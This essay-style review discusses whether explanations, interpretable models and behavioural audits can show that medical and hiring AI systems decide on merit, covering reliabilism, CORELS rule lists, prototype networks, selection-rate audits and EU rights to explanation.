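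Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view called computational reliabilism. Doctors are justified in believing a system's results if it is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Past success alone does not make a process reliable, because it could be luck. The definition therefore compares two probabilities:

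P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that was right by luck)

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- comparisons of its results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is only an artefact of the way people built the model
- its history of successes and failures in use
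- the judgement of experts

They also argue that explanations lead to a regress. The heatmap or decision tree that explains a network comes from a second algorithm, and a doctor needs some reason to believe that this algorithm describes the network correctly. If that reason has to be another explanation, the doctor needs a reason to believe that one too.

The regress can stop, however, because researchers can test an explanation method as they would test a diagnostic system, on cases where they know the answer. The experiments with planted tags and watermarks did this, and many methods did poorly. A method that passed such tests would be trustworthy by the standards of computational reliabilism.

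A more serious problem is that a model can be reliable without deciding on merit. The tag-only model is right 80% of the time, and will remain so for as long as the hospital uses the tag in the same way. A doctor there would have some reason to believe its answers, but no reason to think they depend on the patient's lungs.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes how such reliability can end. In its example, a toxic factory makes severe cancer more common in one postcode. When a scan is unclear, the algorithm correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis for patients who live there. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the algorithm still leans the same way. Some patients have unnecessary surgery, and the error is hard to notice because nobody can see that a tumour would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues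 think that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. An explanation that mentioned the postcode could prompt someone to ask whether the factory was still open, though it would not prove that patients were being overtreated.

They also point out that Durán and Jongsma call transparency unnecessary in one passage and necessary in another. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that reliabilism is a genuine alternative to transparency. They add that their list of evidence can be extended, for example with a measure of how uncertain the system is about each result.

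### What explanations do for doctors

Another dispute is whether explanations help the doctor who reads them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" in medicine. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, these critics accept that explanations can help people study a model in general, but not that they help with an individual patient. A doctor often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single result makes sense, and falls back on intuition.

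The review *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make a system's wrong predictions harder to recognise. Another review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), warns that people use post-hoc explanations to restore confidence in a network, although the explanations may add uncertainty.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem with individual explanations mainly affects images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor may assume that the network responded to the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. In a health record, each feature has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether the patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. This is true, but a clear meaning does not make an explanation faithful. In the earlier example with the tag and the opacity,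 conditional SHAP attributed the decision partly to the opacity, a feature any radiologist would understand, although the opacity had not affected the decision.

They also argue that developers don't have to choose between explaining a system and testing it. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. In response to the comparison with aspirin, they point out that medicine already treats some tools differently from drugs. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because the operator has to know how it can fail.

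These are good reasons to use explanations, but they do not show that verification requires them. An explanation is useful if it leads a developer to reject a bad model, even if no explanation could show that a model is sound.

*"Just" accuracy?* gives a reason for explanations that does not depend on verification. When an AI system helps decide who receives scarce medical resources, accuracy is not enough, because patients are also entitled to a fair procedure. But an unfaithful explanation would not give them the actual reason for the decision.

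### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but, unlike the reliabilists, would replace black boxes with models simple enough for people to read.

The logical part of the argument is that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to do everything the model does, so it would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which ones.

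An explanation can also predict a model's outputs accurately while using different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may have used only those.

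The logical argument proves less than it seems to. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes a reply that compares explanations with the ideal gas law, which simplifies the behaviour of real gases yet helps people understand them. An explanation of a network can likewise omit a great deal and still be useful to an auditor, as long as it does not omit the shortcut. Whether it omits the shortcut depends on the method and the network, and no general argument can guarantee that it won't.

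As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin presents a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

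On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had similar rates of correct and false alarms to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The algorithm searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases classified wrongly) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy that the developers would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong 33% of the time scores 0.36. A list of ten rules that is wrong 30% of the time scores 0.40, so the algorithm prefers the shorter list.

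Anyone can work out the result of any counterfactual test on this model from the list, without running the model. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. It can have no hidden rules that apply only in unusual cases. The list makes it obvious that the model uses sex, but people still have to decide whether sex is an acceptable basis for the prediction.

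### How far interpretable models can go

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have.

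The main drawback of interpretable models is the expert work they require. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that an interpretable model can match a black box only if specialists build a good deal of their knowledge into it. Rudin accepts this drawback for serious decisions. *No silver bullet* (2023) objects that nobody has defined interpretability rigorously and that even simple models need explaining. For example, a decision tree might first split on whether a patient is over 60 and then, on both branches, predict pneumonia if there is an opacity. The path for a 70-year-old patient includes the age split, although age made no difference to the prediction.

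X-rays pose a harder problem, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced one solution, a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with prototypes, typical parts of images it saw in training. When classifying a photograph of a sparrow, it might find that one part resembles a prototype from a known species. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species and chooses the highest total. Unlike a heatmap, these comparisons are part of the decision.

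However, the network measures similarity between activations, not between pictures. One recent version, ProtoViT, represents each prototype by up to four small patches and calculates

similarity = Σₖ (θₖ · zₖ) / (‖θₖ‖ ‖zₖ‖)

where θₖ contains the activations for patch *k* of the prototype and zₖ those for the matching patch of the new image. Each patch adds at most 1, so four patches give a score between −4 and 4. Two patches can have similar activations even if people see no resemblance between them.

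Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated this in *Birds look like cars* with ProtoViT, a network that identified bird species. During training, ProtoViT normally replaces each prototype with the closest match from the training photographs, so that people can look at it. Baniecki and Biecek used the closest matches from photographs of cars instead. The resulting network still identified birds with 85% accuracy, but its explanations were resemblances between parts of birds and parts of cars.

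They built this network deliberately, so it does not show how often ordinary prototypes mislead people. But the same mismatch would be much harder to notice with bird prototypes, because the pictures would look like sensible reasons. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that the marks left by JPEG compression could also disrupt the comparison. If one hospital compressed its X-rays more than another, a prototype that seemed to show a cloudy lung might partly match the compression.

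Concept bottleneck models have a similar weakness. They first predict concepts that people have named, such as an opacity, and then calculate the diagnosis from those concepts alone. A doctor can read the second step, but the first is still a deep network. If it detects an "opacity" partly from the hospital's tag, the diagnosis will still appear to rest on merit.

Rudin also writes that a hospital X-ray network's reliance on the X-ray equipment "would never have gone unnoticed" if its developers had used an interpretable or even an explainable model. This claim is plausible when the model is a short list of rules about named features. The tests with planted tags and blurred backgrounds give it little support for post-hoc explanations, and the prototype networks make it doubtful for images in general.

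Newer designs may do better. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) reports language models with built-in interpretability that match the accuracy of equivalent opaque ones, and concludes that the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy comes from how people design models. But matching accuracy does not show that people can find a shortcut in such a model. To test that, researchers would have to plant shortcuts and see whether people notice them.

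### What behaviour alone can show

Auditors who cannot read a model can still test it from the outside in three main ways.

| Test | What someone has to choose | What a bad result shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | A feature to change | The output depends on that feature | Features that nobody changes |
| Data from a new site | The site | Accuracy depends on something that differs between the sites | Shortcuts that also work at the new site |
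| Results by subgroup | A way to divide the cases | The model does worse in some groups | Groups that nobody recorded |

A counterfactual test gives the clearest answer because it identifies the feature that changed the output. Testing at a new site doesn't require anyone to name a suspicious feature, but the choice of site still matters. To expose the tag-only model, the auditor has to find a hospital that uses its tags differently, without knowing that the tag is the problem.

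Dividing the results into subgroups quickly leaves too little data in each. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, smoking and the presence of a chest drain, define 1,024 groups, so a test set of 1,000 images has less than one image per group on average. Auditors therefore examine only a few attributes at a time, usually ones the hospital already records.

Software can choose some of the attributes and edits to test, as language models did for résumés and generative models did for photographs, but it tests only those it generates.

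### Finding a flaw and certifying merit

A single confirmed case is enough to prove a flaw. If pasting a tag onto an X-ray changes the diagnosis, the network depends on the tag for at least that image, however well it does elsewhere. A case is confirmed only if the edit changed nothing else in the image, the new diagnosis is not due to chance, and an expert agrees that the feature is irrelevant. The expert's judgment is needed because a network that uses a blank corner to correct for exposure would also respond to a change there, without using a shortcut.

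To certify merit, an auditor would have to rule out every such case, and passing many tests is only limited evidence of that. Suppose an auditor pastes a tag onto 300 randomly chosen X-rays and the diagnosis never changes. If the tag changed the diagnosis in 1% of all X-rays, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the tag affects fewer than 1% of images. But the result applies only to that tag and to images like those in the sample. If the network has a shortcut that depends on a mark found on one image in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing the mark.

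Shortcuts can also depend on combinations of features. A network might ignore a tag or a chest drain on its own but respond when both are present. With thirty suspected features, the auditor would have to test 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to rule out such effects.

Explanations do not remove the asymmetry. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one decision covers only that decision, and the next patient's diagnosis might depend on something else. The rule list avoids the problem because people can read the whole model at once. No method described so far lets people do this with a deep network.

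Developers can rule out some shortcuts by withholding information from the network. If they crop every X-ray to the lungs before training and use, the network cannot respond to a tag in the corner. But it may still recognise the hospital from the cropped image, just as the college listed on a résumé can suggest an applicant's race even when the name is removed.

### Audits of selection rates

Some laws rely on behaviour to check automated systems. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year and a notice to candidates, according to The AI Downside's blog post *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026). The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and does not have to include explanations of any decisions.

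American regulators often judge such rates by the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, or possible discrimination. The result can depend on whether the auditor combines data from different jobs. In this invented example, 500 Black and 500 White candidates apply for each type of job.

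| Job | Black candidates selected | White candidates selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) | 1.00 |

The combined figures look perfectly fair, even though both types of job fail the test. Sarah Bana, a researcher on a large study of real applications, told the trade journalist Dunham (2026) that its results showed roughly this pattern, as reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

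*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covered about 4 million applications that a single vendor's algorithms had screened. eWeek's *Stanford Study* identifies the tool as Pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games, and reports that 156 employers used it in the period studied. About one position in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants and one in twenty against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. According to Dunham, about 40,000 more applications would have advanced if the tool had selected these groups at the same rate as the most favoured group.

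The data end in December 2022, so the tool may have changed since then. The figures also do not show that the algorithms relied on race. A gap in selection rates could come from a shortcut, from a relevant difference between the applicants, or from a game that measures something unrelated to the job. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. Counterfactual tests could distinguish some of these causes, but they require access to the algorithm.

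Even an audit of every position would not show that a tool decides on merit. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have nearly equal selection rates in every group, even though it ignored skill.

### A right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people refused a contract after an automated credit check are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The case, C-203/22, concerned a customer turned down by a mobile phone company. A complicated formula is not enough, but a company may meet the requirement by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to reporting a counterfactual test.

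Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including hiring tools. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The AI Downside reports that the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk recruitment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This right applies only to high-risk systems, so the delay may affect it too.

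Before the Court's ruling, Rudin warned that European law did not make clear whether an explanation must be faithful to the model. The ruling's emphasis on what was actually applied suggests that it must be, but the person who receives the explanation usually cannot check whether it is.

An explanation of the decision about one person can expose a shortcut if it is faithful and names the spurious signal. A loan applicant who learned that a different postcode would have changed the result would know what to challenge. But a decision may have several true explanations, and the lender can choose which to give. Suppose the applicant scores 48 points and needs 50. Having $1,000 less debt would add 2 points, and living in another postcode would add 5. The lender can truthfully say that $1,000 less debt would have been enough, without mentioning the postcode.

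A person who sees only one decision also has nothing to compare it with. In the matched-résumé test, the reasons for rejecting Todd Baker looked sound until researchers compared them with the assessment of Tamika Williams, which a real applicant would not normally see.

Explanations are more informative when somebody collects and compares them. If hundreds of rejected applicants compared theirs, they might notice that people with the same debts received different answers in different postcodes. Similarly, Cinà and colleagues suggest that hospital doctors could report a suspicious explanation for one patient so that others can check the model as a whole. Rejected applicants would need a regulator, a union or a researcher to collect and compare their explanations.
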